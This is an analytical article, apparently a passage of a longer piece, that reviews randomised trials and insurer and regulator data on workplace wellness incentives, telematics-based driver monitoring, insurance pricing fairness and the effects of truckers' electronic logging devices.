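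These results rule out the large savings that the programme's supporters expected, but the programme might still have paid for itself. After the researchers capped the few largest medical bills, their 95% confidence interval for the first year ran from a saving of $21 a month per invited employee to an increase of $55. The programme cost about $152 per invited employee that year, so a saving of $21 a month would have covered it. In 2010, Baicker, Cutler and Song reviewed earlier studies and reported that medical costs fell by $3.27 for every dollar spent on such programmes. That figure lies outside even the 99% interval.

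### The same data without the control group

Jones and colleagues then set aside the control group and compared invited employees who joined the programme with those who did not, as many earlier observational studies had done.

Making the experimental results comparable required converting them into an effect per joiner. Invited employees had medical bills about $11 a month higher than the control group's, but only about six in ten invited employees had joined. If the invitation affected only those who joined, the average effect per joiner was about $11 divided by 0.6, or $18 a month.

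| First-year outcome | Joiners compared with non-joiners | Effect of joining, from random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $18 higher |
| Ran in the local race | 5.9 points more likely | 0.3 points more likely |
| Gym visits per year | 3.5 more | 0.1 fewer |
| Left the job | 8.0 points less likely | 2.2 points less likely |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. An employer with only the middle column could report lower medical bills, fitter staff and better retention. (Part of the retention gap may be mechanical, since anyone who quit before the screening could not complete it.)

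Even after the researchers adjusted for a large set of characteristics, including the previous year's medical spending, joiners' bills were still $104 a month lower than non-joiners'. With the same kind of adjustment, the experimental estimate was that bills were $52 a month higher, with a margin of error that excluded the $104 saving. Much of what leads people to join a wellness programme was therefore missing from a fairly rich set of records.

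The Illinois estimates rule out 94 of 112 earlier estimates of the effect of wellness programmes on medical spending and absence. Selection probably does not explain all of the disagreement, because the Illinois estimates also rule out 21 of the 22 earlier estimates from randomised trials. Jones and colleagues suspect that publication bias contributes. Among the 40 studies with enough detail to check, those without a significant result seemed about a third as likely to be published.

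### A trial across 160 worksites

Song and Baicker, who co-wrote the optimistic 2010 review, later ran an experiment, reported in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019). They randomised worksites instead of individuals, which captures influences between colleagues, such as a group that starts walking together at lunch. At a large American warehouse retailer, 20 worksites with 4,037 employees received a programme on nutrition, exercise, stress and similar topics, run by registered dietitians. Another 140 worksites, with 28,937 employees, received no programme.

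After 18 months, 69.8% of survey respondents at worksites with the programme said they exercised regularly, against 61.9% at comparison sites, and 69.2% said they were actively managing their weight, against 54.7%. Song and Baicker found no significant effect on the other 78 outcomes. These included ten clinical measures, such as blood pressure and body mass index (weight relative to height), as well as medical spending, absence and job performance.

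Both improvements were self-reported. Employees may have exercised more, but not enough to change the clinical measures, or they may have learned from the programme which answers sounded good. The evidence is also thin, since under half of the staff took part in the surveys and screenings, and employees completed an average of only 1.3 of the eight modules. There was a similar mismatch in the second year in Illinois. According to J-PAL, invited employees believed they were less likely to have high blood pressure, cholesterol or glucose, but their measurements had not improved.

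A longer follow-up reached the same conclusion. MedCity News reports that after three years Song and Baicker found no significant difference in health outcomes, medical spending or retention between 25 worksites that had received the programme and 135 that had not. Miller (2021), in *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value*, notes that other research has found lasting gains from help with chronic conditions, so the results may not apply to more targeted medical support.

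### How a reward becomes a charge

Outside research funds paid for the Illinois rewards, so no employee bore the cost. An employer that pays for rewards through health insurance premiums has to raise the money from somebody. Savings on medical bills could cover the rewards, but neither trial found any savings.

If a share p of employees joins and gets a discount of d, the employer has to raise the standard price by p × d to collect the same total as before. Non-joiners therefore pay p × d more, and joiners pay (1 − p) × d less. With a $50 monthly discount and the 56% participation seen in Illinois, non-joiners pay $28 more and joiners $22 less. If 90% join, non-joiners pay $45 more and joiners $5 less. As participation rises, the programme comes closer to a simple fine on the people who stay out.

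In Illinois, employees who did not join had higher medical bills, and about 28% of them were in the lowest quarter of the salary range, compared with about 21% of joiners. Horwitz, Kelly and DiNardo warned in 2013 that wellness incentives could save employers money by shifting costs to unhealthy workers, and Jones and colleagues consider their own results broadly consistent with that. However, costs would not simply shift from high earners to low earners, because the highest earners were also less likely to join.

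A programme could be profitable for an employer without improving anyone's health if it attracted or kept workers with low medical costs. Jones and colleagues calculated how large this effect would need to be. About 22% of eligible employees joined, at $271 each, so the programme cost about $59 per eligible employee. After the programme began, joiners' medical bills were $1,658 a year lower than non-joiners', or $1,387 lower after subtracting the $271 cost of joining. The employer would therefore break even if the share of its workforce who resembled joiners rose by about 4.3 percentage points ($59 divided by $1,387). The trial showed no effect on retention over 30 months, and the top of its confidence interval was 2.4 points. The programme might still attract healthier recruits, which the experiment could not test.

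### What a screening, a weight or a step count misses

Missing a screening is a poor sign of bad health. In Illinois, people with very high medical bills were less likely to join, but so were people who had no medical bills the year before. A surcharge for not joining would therefore fall on some of the sickest employees and some of the healthiest. It would also fall more often on people who worked over 50 hours a week, who may simply have lacked the time.

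The measurements leave out a great deal. Before the programme started, 73% of the invited employees reported a chronic condition and 60% rated their health as very good or excellent, so at least 33% did both. A screening can detect high blood pressure or high cholesterol, but one day's reading doesn't show how long the person has had the problem, how well they manage it, or what else they do to stay healthy.

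Weight has similar problems. Two people can weigh the same when one has just lost 20 pounds and the other has just gained 20, and the scale doesn't separate muscle from fat. If someone gains weight while giving up smoking, the scale records the gain but not the more important change, which is an unseen offset that a more accurate scale would also miss. A step counter gives no credit to swimmers or wheelchair users, and it misses a warehouse worker's shift if the phone has to stay in a locker. It can also count steps that nobody took. Partly because of such cases, American law requires some wellness schemes to offer another way to earn the reward.

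Jones and colleagues also relied on partial records. Their administrative measures of exercise were card swipes at the campus gym and the published results of a local race. These would miss an employee who started walking to work, although the researchers also asked about physical activity in their surveys.

### A simulated insurance programme

Evidence on drivers is more encouraging. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) simulated an insurer's telematics programme in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*. They recruited drivers across the United States through Facebook and Instagram and recorded their driving for six weeks with a phone app that used the same scoring methods as many insurers. They then randomly assigned 1,449 of the drivers to four groups for 12 weeks.

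The control group received no feedback. The other three groups received weekly text messages about their driving and could earn up to $100 at the end, depending on their average score for speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. One group received all four scores. Drivers in the second had to focus on their worst behaviour, with a target slightly above their previous score, and drivers in the third chose their own behaviour and target.

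All three feedback groups drove more safely than the control group, by 2.6 to 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent speeding was 11% to 13% lower, hard braking 16% to 21% lower and rapid acceleration 16% to 25% lower. Setting targets made no significant difference. The improvements were similar across age groups, sexes and racial groups. Rural drivers seemed to improve less than others in two of the groups, but there were only 186 of them, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

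A simple before-and-after comparison would understate the effect of the feedback. Drivers who received all four scores went from about 8.5 hard brakes per 100 miles to 7.8, while the control group went from 8.8 to 9.7 over the same weeks. Something, perhaps the season, was making drivers brake hard more often, and the feedback more than offset it.

Phone use did not fall, probably because of how the scores were set. At the start, drivers held their phones for 6.3% of their driving time and scored about 93 on average for phone use, but they sped for only 4.0% of the time and scored about 71 for that. A driver comparing these scores would sensibly work on speed. Only about a quarter of drivers in the feedback groups said they had tried to improve their phone use in the first week, and the researchers assigned it as a target to just 4% of the group whose targets they set. They recommend that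 insurers put scores on a common scale before showing them to customers. Earlier trials that concentrated on phone use did reduce it, so drivers can change this habit.

Drivers in the feedback groups earned an average of only $2.67 more than the control group would have earned for its driving. Most of the $100 rewarded drivers for how they already drove, so each extra point was worth about a dollar. Perhaps drivers didn't know this, or the feedback itself mattered more than the payment. The trial cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of payment, because every group that received feedback could also earn money.

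Six weeks after the feedback and payments ended, the three groups still had better overall scores than the control group, although some gains on single behaviours were no longer significant. Ebert and colleagues suggest that this should ease insurers' worry that drivers behave well only while monitored. But the drivers knew the app was still recording, so the follow-up shows that the improvement outlasted the payments and is weaker evidence about what happens when monitoring stops.

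The trial also bears on the argument between Consumer Reports and Nationwide about yellow lights. If drivers had avoided hard braking by racing through junctions, speeding might have risen, but it fell. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the reward also covered speeding and the result may not apply to a programme that penalises only braking. The app also counted speeding only at 10 miles per hour or more above the limit, and it did not record rolling through stop signs.

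The trial also did not show fewer crashes. In its exit survey, 5.2% of drivers in the control group reported a crash during the study, the same share as in the other groups combined. In an account by Penn Medicine, Ebert estimated that if everyone enrolled in a programme like this, the country could have 300,000 fewer crashes a year, about 5% of the total. Only 72 drivers in the trial reported a crash, far too few to detect a 5% reduction, so the estimate depends on the link between the recorded behaviours and crashes.

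The survey is also a reason to be careful with self-reports like those in the wellness trials. Just over half of the control drivers agreed that the programme had helped them drive more safely, although they had received no feedback and their average score had not changed since the first six weeks.

### Taking money away instead of adding it

If people mind a loss more than a missed gain, as the golfers' view of surcharges suggests, a payment that starts at $100 and shrinks with each fault should change behaviour more than one that starts at zero and grows to the same final amount. Presenting a payment as something to lose is called loss framing, and it matters for automated penalties because most of them take something away.

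Stevenson and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour*, randomly assigned drivers to a control group, a group that received weekly feedback, or a group that received the feedback and a financial incentive that shrank if their risky driving passed a threshold. Over 28 weeks, 174 drivers made at least one trip. Neither feedback group significantly reduced its chance of speeding, hard braking or hard acceleration on a given trip, but the group with the incentive improved its overall driving score by 2.6 points out of 100 compared with the control group.

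The lowest gain in the American trial, where drivers built up a reward, was also 2.6 points. The two trials used different scores and different sums, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it does not suggest that the threat of loss worked much better. A proper test would randomly assign drivers to build up a reward or risk losing the same amount, which neither trial did. Stevenson and colleagues had only 174 drivers, so they could also have missed moderate effects on the separate behaviours. They considered the estimates for the group that could lose money large enough to justify further research.

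### Small coupons for 86 Greek drivers

Rewards may also work better for some drivers than others. *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* is a study of 86 volunteers in Greece who received only feedback from a phone app for about three months. The app's maker then ran two short challenges. In December 2024, drivers could earn a €2 food-delivery coupon by keeping a speeding score above 80 over enough trips. In the second challenge, which ended in February 2025, drivers could earn a €5 fuel voucher with an overall score above 75.

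The researchers sorted the drivers into three types based on the first three months, as *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* (2025) describes:

| Type of driver | Share of driving spent speeding, before | During the second challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| High-risk | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| Cautious, driving little | Lowest of the three | No significant change |

In the first challenge, average drivers improved only slightly, and high-risk drivers exceeded the limit by less, but not significantly less often. Even after the second challenge, high-risk drivers sped more than twice as often as average drivers. The cautious drivers had little room to improve, so a coupon for scoring above a fixed level pays them for driving as they always had, much as the Illinois reward paid people who would have come to the screening anyway.

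The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the coupons caused these changes. Winter weather or holiday traffic might have slowed everyone down. The high-risk drivers' results are especially hard to interpret because the researchers chose them for their bad records in the autumn. Some of those records probably reflected an unusually bad few months, and such drivers tend to look better later whatever anyone does (regression to the mean). This would affect average drivers much less, so their improvement is somewhat more convincing. Two of the study's four authors worked for the company that makes the app.

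### Modest rewards and severe penalties

Most of these experiments tested small sums. The Illinois programme paid up to $650 over two years, and the American driving trial up to $100, but Jones and colleagues calculate that American employers could offer wellness rewards or penalties of more than $5,000 a year on an average family insurance plan. A driver who would ignore a dollar a point might try hard to avoid losing an insurance policy or a job, both by driving better and by hiding faults. The trials provide little evidence about the balance between these two responses, because their rewards gave people little reason to hide anything.

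The Illinois rewards also depended on taking part, not on reaching a target weight or blood pressure. The trial therefore shows who turns up when an employer pays for attendance, but not what people do to pass a health test. In the American driving trial, the money did depend on results, but a low score could only reduce a driver's bonus, not raise their insurance bill.

These trials are also limited by their reliance on volunteers. Random assignment makes the groups within a trial comparable, but it doesn't make them resemble the people who refused to take part. In Illinois, 61% of those invited never entered the study, and the people who did enter already had lower medical bills and went to the gym more. The American drivers answered an advertisement that offered $150 and the chance to "be safer". People who have to accept monitoring to keep a job or a benefit may respond quite differently,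 and more of them may have circumstances that the system records badly.

The trials measured average changes in behaviour and health, and none counted false penalties. An average can improve while a scheme treats some people wrongly. The driving app, for example, did not record whether a hard brake was the driver's fault. To find out how often its scores were wrong, researchers would have to investigate individual cases with more information than the app recorded.

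## Insurers' driving records: who enrols, what is scored and who pays more

The driving trials were too small to detect a change in crashes. Insurers' records, which cover claims from hundreds of thousands of customers, are large enough. But customers choose whether to accept monitoring, so any comparison has to separate differences in who enrols (the selection effect) from changes in driving caused by monitoring (the behaviour effect).

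### Safer drivers and safer driving

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) analysed a major American insurer's records on more than a million customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could agree to plug a device into their car for up to six months. The insurer told them that it tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, but not exactly how it turned these into a discount. Customers got an average of 4.6% off for joining. When they renewed, the price depended on their score. The average change was a discount of about 7%, though a bad score could raise the price.

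Because monitoring stopped after the first period, Jin and Vasserman could compare the same customers' claims during and after it. Unmonitored customers served as a control for anything that changed for everyone. The simplest version of the calculation, which doesn't adjust for age, car or driving record, implies these rates:

| Claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First six months | Following year |
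|---|---|---|
| Drivers who completed monitoring | 32 | 39 |
| Unmonitored drivers | 45 | 44 |

In the first six months, monitored drivers had 13 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers. If monitoring had not changed how anyone drove, the gap should have stayed about the same after the device came out, but it shrank to 5. So roughly 8 of the 13 come from the behaviour effect and 5 from selection. After adjusting for the characteristics the insurer uses in pricing, the behaviour effect accounts for 9 of 14, or the 64% that the paper reports.

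Customers who completed monitoring had 23% fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. The device recorded for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full six months would cut claims by about 30%.

This is better evidence than an improved driving score, because a driver who protects a score by rolling through stop signs doesn't avoid crashes. Jin and Vasserman also concentrated on liability cover, where the crash involves somebody else and is harder for the driver to keep quiet about. However, they counted claims per six months rather than per mile, so a customer who drove less would also appear safer.

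The estimate applies only to people who chose monitoring, and others may be less able to change how they drive. The data cannot show whether drivers responded to the money or to being monitored. Jin and Vasserman had no claims records from before customers joined, so they compared the two groups' claims trends after monitoring ended and found no difference.

The improvement didn't last after the insurer's customers returned the device, and their claims rose. They kept their discounts, so in later years the insurer was paying partly for care they had taken only temporarily. The gains in the trial by Ebert and colleagues did last, but there the app kept recording after the payments ended.

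Scores still predicted later claims. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth had about 40% more. This large difference supports charging the groups different prices, but a score is much weaker evidence that any particular driver is dangerous. Unmonitored drivers had 44 claims per 1,000 drivers, so the worst-scoring fifth had about 62, which means more than nine in ten of them had no claim in that period.

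### Why the unmonitored group did not collapse

Economists might have expected nearly everyone to end up monitored. If the safest drivers enrol, the remaining drivers are riskier on average, and the insurer raises their price. The safest of them then have a reason to enrol, which raises the average risk again, and so on until only the worst drivers are unmonitored. This is called unravelling, and Jin and Vasserman trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Milgrom.

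That did not happen here, where only 10% to 20% of new customers typically completed monitoring and the insurer didn't raise the price for the rest. Jin and Vasserman explain this with a model of customers' choices, estimated with data from three Midwestern states. They find that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93, about 12% of a year's premium, to accept monitoring. The average discounts would save such a customer only about $45 in the first year, although a confident driver could expect more. The $93 is inferred from what customers did, so it could reflect concern about privacy, the effort of driving carefully, or a misunderstanding of the offer.

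Competition also protected the unmonitored group. An insurer that surcharged these customers heavily would have lost many of them to rivals that didn't monitor. Jin and Vasserman calculate that the most profitable policy would have been a surcharge of only 2.7% for refusing, with a discount of 22.1% for joining. Even then, monitored drivers would have made up just 4.4% of the market, compared with 3.0% under the insurer's actual prices. (Regulators' dislike of price rises also helps to explain why the actual surcharge was zero.)

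This explanation depends on the market at the time. No other insurer offered monitoring in those three states until the second half of 2016. By 2023, 54 of the 126 car insurers that reported to Maryland's regulator were using driving data in some way. If most insurers monitored and most customers accepted, refusing could become expensive, because customers who refused would have fewer other insurers to choose from.

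The insurer kept its scores private, so a driver with a mistaken bad score could move to a rival that couldn't see it. But many people don't shop around, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer gave up about $284 a year by not switching. Good drivers couldn't take their scores to a rival, so the insurer didn't have to pass on the full saving. Customers who completed monitoring had 22% fewer claims in the following period than unmonitored customers, but their average extra discount was 7%. Their prices may already have reflected some of the difference in claims because of their age or driving record.

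### Customers who leave and customers who stop looking

In *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) studied 135,540 new customers of a major American insurer in 15 states between 2012 and 2014. Of these customers, 30% enrolled in the insurer's driver-monitoring programme, which never imposed a surcharge. After six months, enrolled drivers braked hard 21% less often. They received permanent discounts averaging 12%.

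The raw data show a much larger improvement. Drivers averaged 5.5 hard brakes a day in the first week and fewer than 3 in the last, a fall of over 45%. But about 35% of drivers left before six months, many of them in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer updated their discounts. Drivers with more hard brakes seem to have been more likely to leave, which would lower the average among those who remained. The overall score rose by 5.8 points among everyone recorded but by 4.0 points among drivers who stayed for all 26 weeks, so about a third of the apparent improvement in the score came from a change in who was being measured.

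Soleymanian and colleagues couldn't compare enrolled drivers with unmonitored ones, because nobody recorded how the unmonitored customers braked. Their result is therefore weaker evidence that monitoring changed how people drove than a fall in claims would be. They found that drivers improved more in states with higher premiums, where a percentage discount is worth more, which suggests that the discount mattered as well as the device's beep at each hard brake.

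Customers who joined this programme were 39 years old on average, compared with 49 for those who declined, and the insurer's ordinary formula rated them as slightly riskier. Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, report that 10% to 15% of customers at a large Canadian insurer chose monitoring, and that an unusually high share of them were risky. They attribute this to Ontario's high premiums for young or accident-prone drivers, which make any discount attractive.

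This partly fits Jin and Vasserman's evidence. An enrolled 22-year-old can be riskier than the average customer and still be safer than other 22-year-olds. But monitored drivers in Jin and Vasserman's data had fewer claims even before any adjustment for age, so the programmes probably attracted different people. Neither insurers nor regulators can assume that volunteers are an insurer's best drivers.

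Feedback without a financial incentive seems to achieve less. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2025) followed 498 new customers of an insurer in a Western European country for 35 weeks. A phone app scored every trip and showed where each fault occurred, but the score didn't affect what customers paid. Almost all the customers who used the app did so mainly in the first few weeks, and for only a few minutes a week.

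Of the 212 drivers with at least eight weeks of scores, 30 improved steadily, but about 21 could have appeared to improve by luck. The researchers accepted a trend as real if there was up to a 20% chance of seeing one that strong from random variation alone. Drivers with the worst scores in their first week did better afterwards, but some of them had probably just had a bad first week.

Among drivers who started with low scores, those who improved had generally spent more time in the app. The feedback may have helped them, or people who were already trying to improve may have been more interested in reading it. The drivers who used the app most already had the highest scores.

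### What Maryland's regulator found

Regulators can see more of what insurers currently do with these scores than researchers can. In December 2024, the Maryland Insurance Administration surveyed 18 insurers that collected about 81% of the state's car insurance premiums. Sixteen of them had a telematics programme. In 2023, these programmes covered 303,845 policies, or 13.2% of the 16 insurers' total, up from 9.5% in 2021.

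All 16 insurers said their processing was fully automated. Many regularly audit the data or use software to look for anomalies, but the survey doesn't describe a person reviewing a score before it changes a price. Nine insurers had a written governance programme for their algorithms, and two more were preparing one. All 16 said they could produce data to justify an increase if a customer's complaint went to a hearing, though some would need extra time to gather it.

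For 2023, the survey reports what happened at renewal because of the driving score:

| Effect of the score on the premium | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 62,233 | 23.6% |
| Decrease | 82,170 | 31.2% |
| No change | 119,300 | 45.2% |

The Maryland Insurance Administration concludes that enrolling gave a policyholder only about a 31% chance of a lower premium, but its own caveats make this hard to accept. Its table excludes programmes that don't change prices at renewal. It counts some policies under "no change" only because they started in 2023 and weren't due for renewal until 2024. It also leaves out customers who cancelled or left the programme during the year. If many of them left because of bad scores, as Soleymanian and colleagues suspected some drivers in their study did, the table understates how often scores hurt customers.

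The survey counts only the effect of the score, so a customer whose score got worse appears as an "increase" even if their total premium fell for other reasons. It also compares each policy with its own earlier price, which may already have included a discount for enrolling. A driver whose discount shrinks from 15% to 10% would count as an increase but still pay less than if they had never joined. The survey doesn't give the size of the changes, so it can't show how many customers paid more than they would have without monitoring.

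Most of the insurers, fourteen in all, send customers a notice when the score raises the premium. One doesn't, and another shows the projected discount in its app. The regulator said it was following up with both.

On policies with several drivers, one driver can usually enrol without the others. Most insurers then give each unmonitored driver a neutral score and average it with the monitored scores. Suppose one member of a couple has earned a 20% discount and the other has refused monitoring. If the neutral score is worth 0%, their policy gets a 10% discount. A 20% surcharge would also be halved. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalising someone for missing data, but it gives a household a reason to enrol only its most careful driver.

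### Trips as a passenger

An insurer can give a neutral score to someone it knows it hasn't observed, but this doesn't help when a phone app mistakes a passenger for the driver.

Suppose a customer drives 100 trips and brakes hard once on 10 of them. She also rides to work 20 times as a passenger with a colleague who brakes hard once on each trip. If the app wrongly attributes these trips to her, it records 30 hard brakes in 120 trips, or 25 per 100 instead of 10. Recording for longer won't fix the score if she keeps riding with the same colleague.

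Many insurers in the Maryland Insurance Administration's survey allow only a short time for correcting such trips, which helps only customers who open the app regularly. In the study of European drivers, the drivers mostly stopped opening it after a few weeks. They had no money at stake, so people who do might be more attentive. But the customers who used the app most already had the best scores, so the people with the most to gain from a correction may be the least likely to make one.

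The survey didn't ask how many trips customers corrected or how many errors they missed, so nobody can work out the rate of false penalties from its figures. An insurer could estimate that rate by asking a random sample of customers about recent trips, including customers who had never flagged one.

A device in the car avoids recording passengers as drivers, but it records anyone who drives the car. Some Maryland insurers said that the policyholder alone decides whether to install one. So a son or daughter who borrows the car can affect the family's premium without having agreed to be monitored.

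### What braking, night driving and phone movement predict

The best evidence that driving data predict a person's crashes comes from a score that combines several behaviours. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the first period after monitoring. Because the score is combined, their result can't show how much each behaviour contributed. In the programme that Soleymanian and colleagues studied, mileage and hard braking together explained about 60% of the variation in daily scores.

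Evidence on hard braking alone mostly concerns roads. The link that Li and colleagues found in California and Virginia probably reflects lasting features of the roads, because they compared recent months of braking with crashes from several earlier years. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) uses data from the telematics arm of an Italian insurance group to analyse 3.4 million sudden braking and acceleration events on 24,673 stretches of road in Milan over six weeks of 2023. The paper cites earlier studies in which such events reflected features of the built environment, and examines whether they could help a city decide where to put cycle lanes. Insurers use the same kind of event as evidence about drivers.

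An insurer could separate the driver's effect from the road's by comparing each driver with others on the same road. Most already have the data, since the Maryland survey lists location and trip route among what programmes collect. A commuter who brakes hard three times a week at a difficult merge might be gentler than the average driver there. The adjustment makes more sense for judging how well someone drives than for setting a price, since a person who uses a dangerous road every day may be more likely to crash.

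A trip with fewer hard brakes can also be the more dangerous one. Lee, Badescu and Lin (2026), in *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment*, used recordings of six drivers in Spain who each drove the same routes normally, aggressively and while simulating drowsiness. For one driver's three motorway trips, they set a threshold at the sharpest 0.5% of braking readings. The normal trip had 41 readings beyond it and the drowsy trip had 31, so a simple count would rate the drowsy trip as safer. But the drowsy trip had 10 readings among the sharpest 0.1%, and the normal trip had none.

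This evidence comes from one driver pretending to be sleepy, so it shows only that the error is possible. It fits how inattention works, since a driver who hasn't noticed the car in front doesn't brake early or often. Lee and colleagues propose giving rarer, sharper events more weight. That would help here, but it would also increase the penalty for an emergency stop that saved a pedestrian.

Braking counts may miss drowsiness, so insurers have a reason to use the time of day as well, though it is an indirect signal. A nurse who slept all afternoon may be more alert at 2 a.m. than an office worker who has been awake for 20 hours, but the app records similar trips for both. The nurse may also be on nearly empty roads. Night driving counted towards the score that Jin and Vasserman studied, but their result doesn't show whether including it improved the prediction, either overall or for people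 who regularly work at night.

Handheld phone use is easier to connect with risky driving. *Handheld Cellphone Use and Risky Driving in Adolescents* examined more than 12,000 trips by teenagers who had held a licence for less than a year. Handheld use and speeding were associated with sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking, but the drivers' individual characteristics and rain or snow were not. The study did not measure crashes, and it included too little night driving to say much about it.

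Phone movement is only a rough measure of handheld use, since a phone can also slide off a seat. The Maryland list also includes screen activation, handheld calls and hands-free calls. Combining these with motion should reduce the errors, but not the confusion between drivers and passengers.

In newer cars, a forward-collision warning might show that a hard stop had a cause. But if the car brakes by itself, which some programmes also record, the insurer has to decide whether the driver was careless or the system was too sensitive.

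### Age, credit and territory

Insurers have long set prices using characteristics such as age, credit history and home address. Many people consider this unfair because it charges a careful driver for the record of a group. Supporters of telematics argue that it lets insurers set prices by how each person drives instead.

Boucher and Pigeon tested the idea on artificial records of 100,000 policies, modelled on a Canadian insurer's data, and then checked the main results on the insurer's real records. They predicted claims from driving data and ordinary factors such as the car's age, leaving out the driver's age, sex, marital status, credit score and territory. They then asked whether each of these five factors still predicted claims that the model had missed. If a factor did not, the driving data had made it redundant.

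Driving data greatly reduced the need for age, sex and marital status. The result for age matters most, because sex and marital status had predicted little anyway. In the artificial data, territory also became much less predictive, and credit score somewhat less. Both kept much more of their predictive value in the insurer's real records, so the insurer would still have a commercial reason to use them. In that case, the driving score would add to the old factors instead of replacing them.

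The test also can't show why driving data made age redundant. The data may have captured risky things that young drivers do more often, such as accelerating hard, in which case a careful 20-year-old would benefit. Or it may have captured habits that are merely typical of young people, such as driving at weekends, in which case the insurer would still be charging for age indirectly. An insurer could check whether careful young drivers get lower prices than careless ones.

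Consumer advocates similarly argue that people brake hard because they live among busy junctions, and drive at night because of their shifts, so insurers that score these behaviours charge them for where they live and when they work.

The road studies partly support this argument for braking. Street layout clearly affects how often drivers brake hard, and people drive a lot near home. But if hard braking were mostly a stand-in for neighbourhood, driving data should have made territory redundant in the Canadian records, and it didn't. Driving data and territory seem to provide partly different information. They could still overlap, so a driver could pay twice for the same bad junction if an insurer calculates the territory charge and the driving discount separately.

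The argument about jobs seems stronger. Soleymanian and colleagues found that enrolled customers braked less hard over time but drove as many miles as before, and suggested that commuting might largely determine mileage. The same is probably true of night driving. A cleaner on the late shift can learn to brake earlier, but she can't stop driving at night without changing jobs. Charging her more for night driving gives her almost no incentive to drive differently, so the insurer can defend the charge only as a forecast of her risk. For that it needs evidence that night driving predicts crashes among people like her, not just evidence that the combined score predicts crashes.

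### Testing for racial gaps without race data

It is even harder to find out whether driving scores treat racial groups differently. Boucher and Pigeon had no data on race, and neither do most insurers. Regulators in Colorado and New York have therefore considered letting insurers infer it. The usual method combines a person's name with the racial make-up of their area to estimate the probability that they belong to each group.

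Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked this method using about 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. They gave each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postal area. These premiums don't depend on a driving score, but the exercise shows how well the method works.

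| Average monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 more | $3.42 more |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 more | $3.32 more |
| Asian voters | $2.04 more | $1.77 more |

The inferred labels overstated the gap for Black voters by more than a quarter and understated the other two gaps. Adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the Black–white gap under both methods, but the gap from inferred labels was still about 30% too large.

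The method's labelling errors can both narrow and widen the measured gap. It labelled about 140,000 Black voters as white and about 82,000 white voters as Black. Mixing the groups makes their average premiums more alike, and on its own it would have reduced the measured gap from $2.66 to $1.71. But because the method uses addresses, it is more likely to label a white person as Black in an area with many Black residents. If premiums there are high, that person's high premium counts towards the average for Black drivers. In North Carolina, errors linked to location more than cancelled out the effect of mixing.

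Driving scores are probably vulnerable to the same problem, because hard braking also depends on where people live and drive. An audit that infers race could find a gap that came partly from the inference, or miss a real one. It would be hard to tell which had happened without some self-reported data on race.

An insurer could ask a sample of monitored customers to report their race voluntarily, then compare the later claims of customers of different races who had the same score. If Black customers who scored 60 had fewer claims than white customers who scored 60, the score would overstate Black customers' risk. Claims are rare, so the sample would have to be very large. It would also leave out customers who refused monitoring or chose not to report their race.

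## When monitoring moves the risk elsewhere

Jin and Vasserman could measure the effect of monitoring because the insurer's devices came out of the cars after a few months, while the claims records continued. Researchers can make similar measurements whenever monitoring starts or stops for reasons unrelated to the behaviour of the people monitored. Economists call such a change a natural experiment, because it partly substitutes for random assignment.

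To reveal conduct that the monitor misses, the study needs a second record that someone else keeps in the same way before and after the change. For instance, a red-light camera photographs cars that cross on red, while police reports cover every kind of crash at the junction. The study also needs a comparison group that the change did not affect, like Jin and Vasserman's unmonitored customers. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in that group's outcomes from the change in the monitored group's outcomes. It gives the right answer only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

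In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman gave a reason to look for hidden effects of this kind. *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) summarises his idea that seat belts and other safety measures may make drivers feel safer and so drive more carelessly, which causes more crashes and moves some of the danger on to pedestrians. Automated penalties can produce a similar result because drivers want to avoid the penalty or make up for what they lose by obeying the rule, rather than because they feel safer.

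### Truck drivers and their hours

American rules limit how long truck drivers may work each day and week. For decades drivers kept their own logs on paper. Some may have falsified them to hide extra hours, according to *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016), from the insurer-funded IIHS. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all long-distance trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device, which uses data from the engine to record driving time. Strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

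Most drivers who haul freight for hire are paid by how much they deliver, so a limit on hours that they can't evade cuts their income. They can recover some of it by driving faster. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles per hour, would have to average about 65 to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, looked for this response in about 4 million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking firms had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them. Eight of these firms served as the comparison group, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works.

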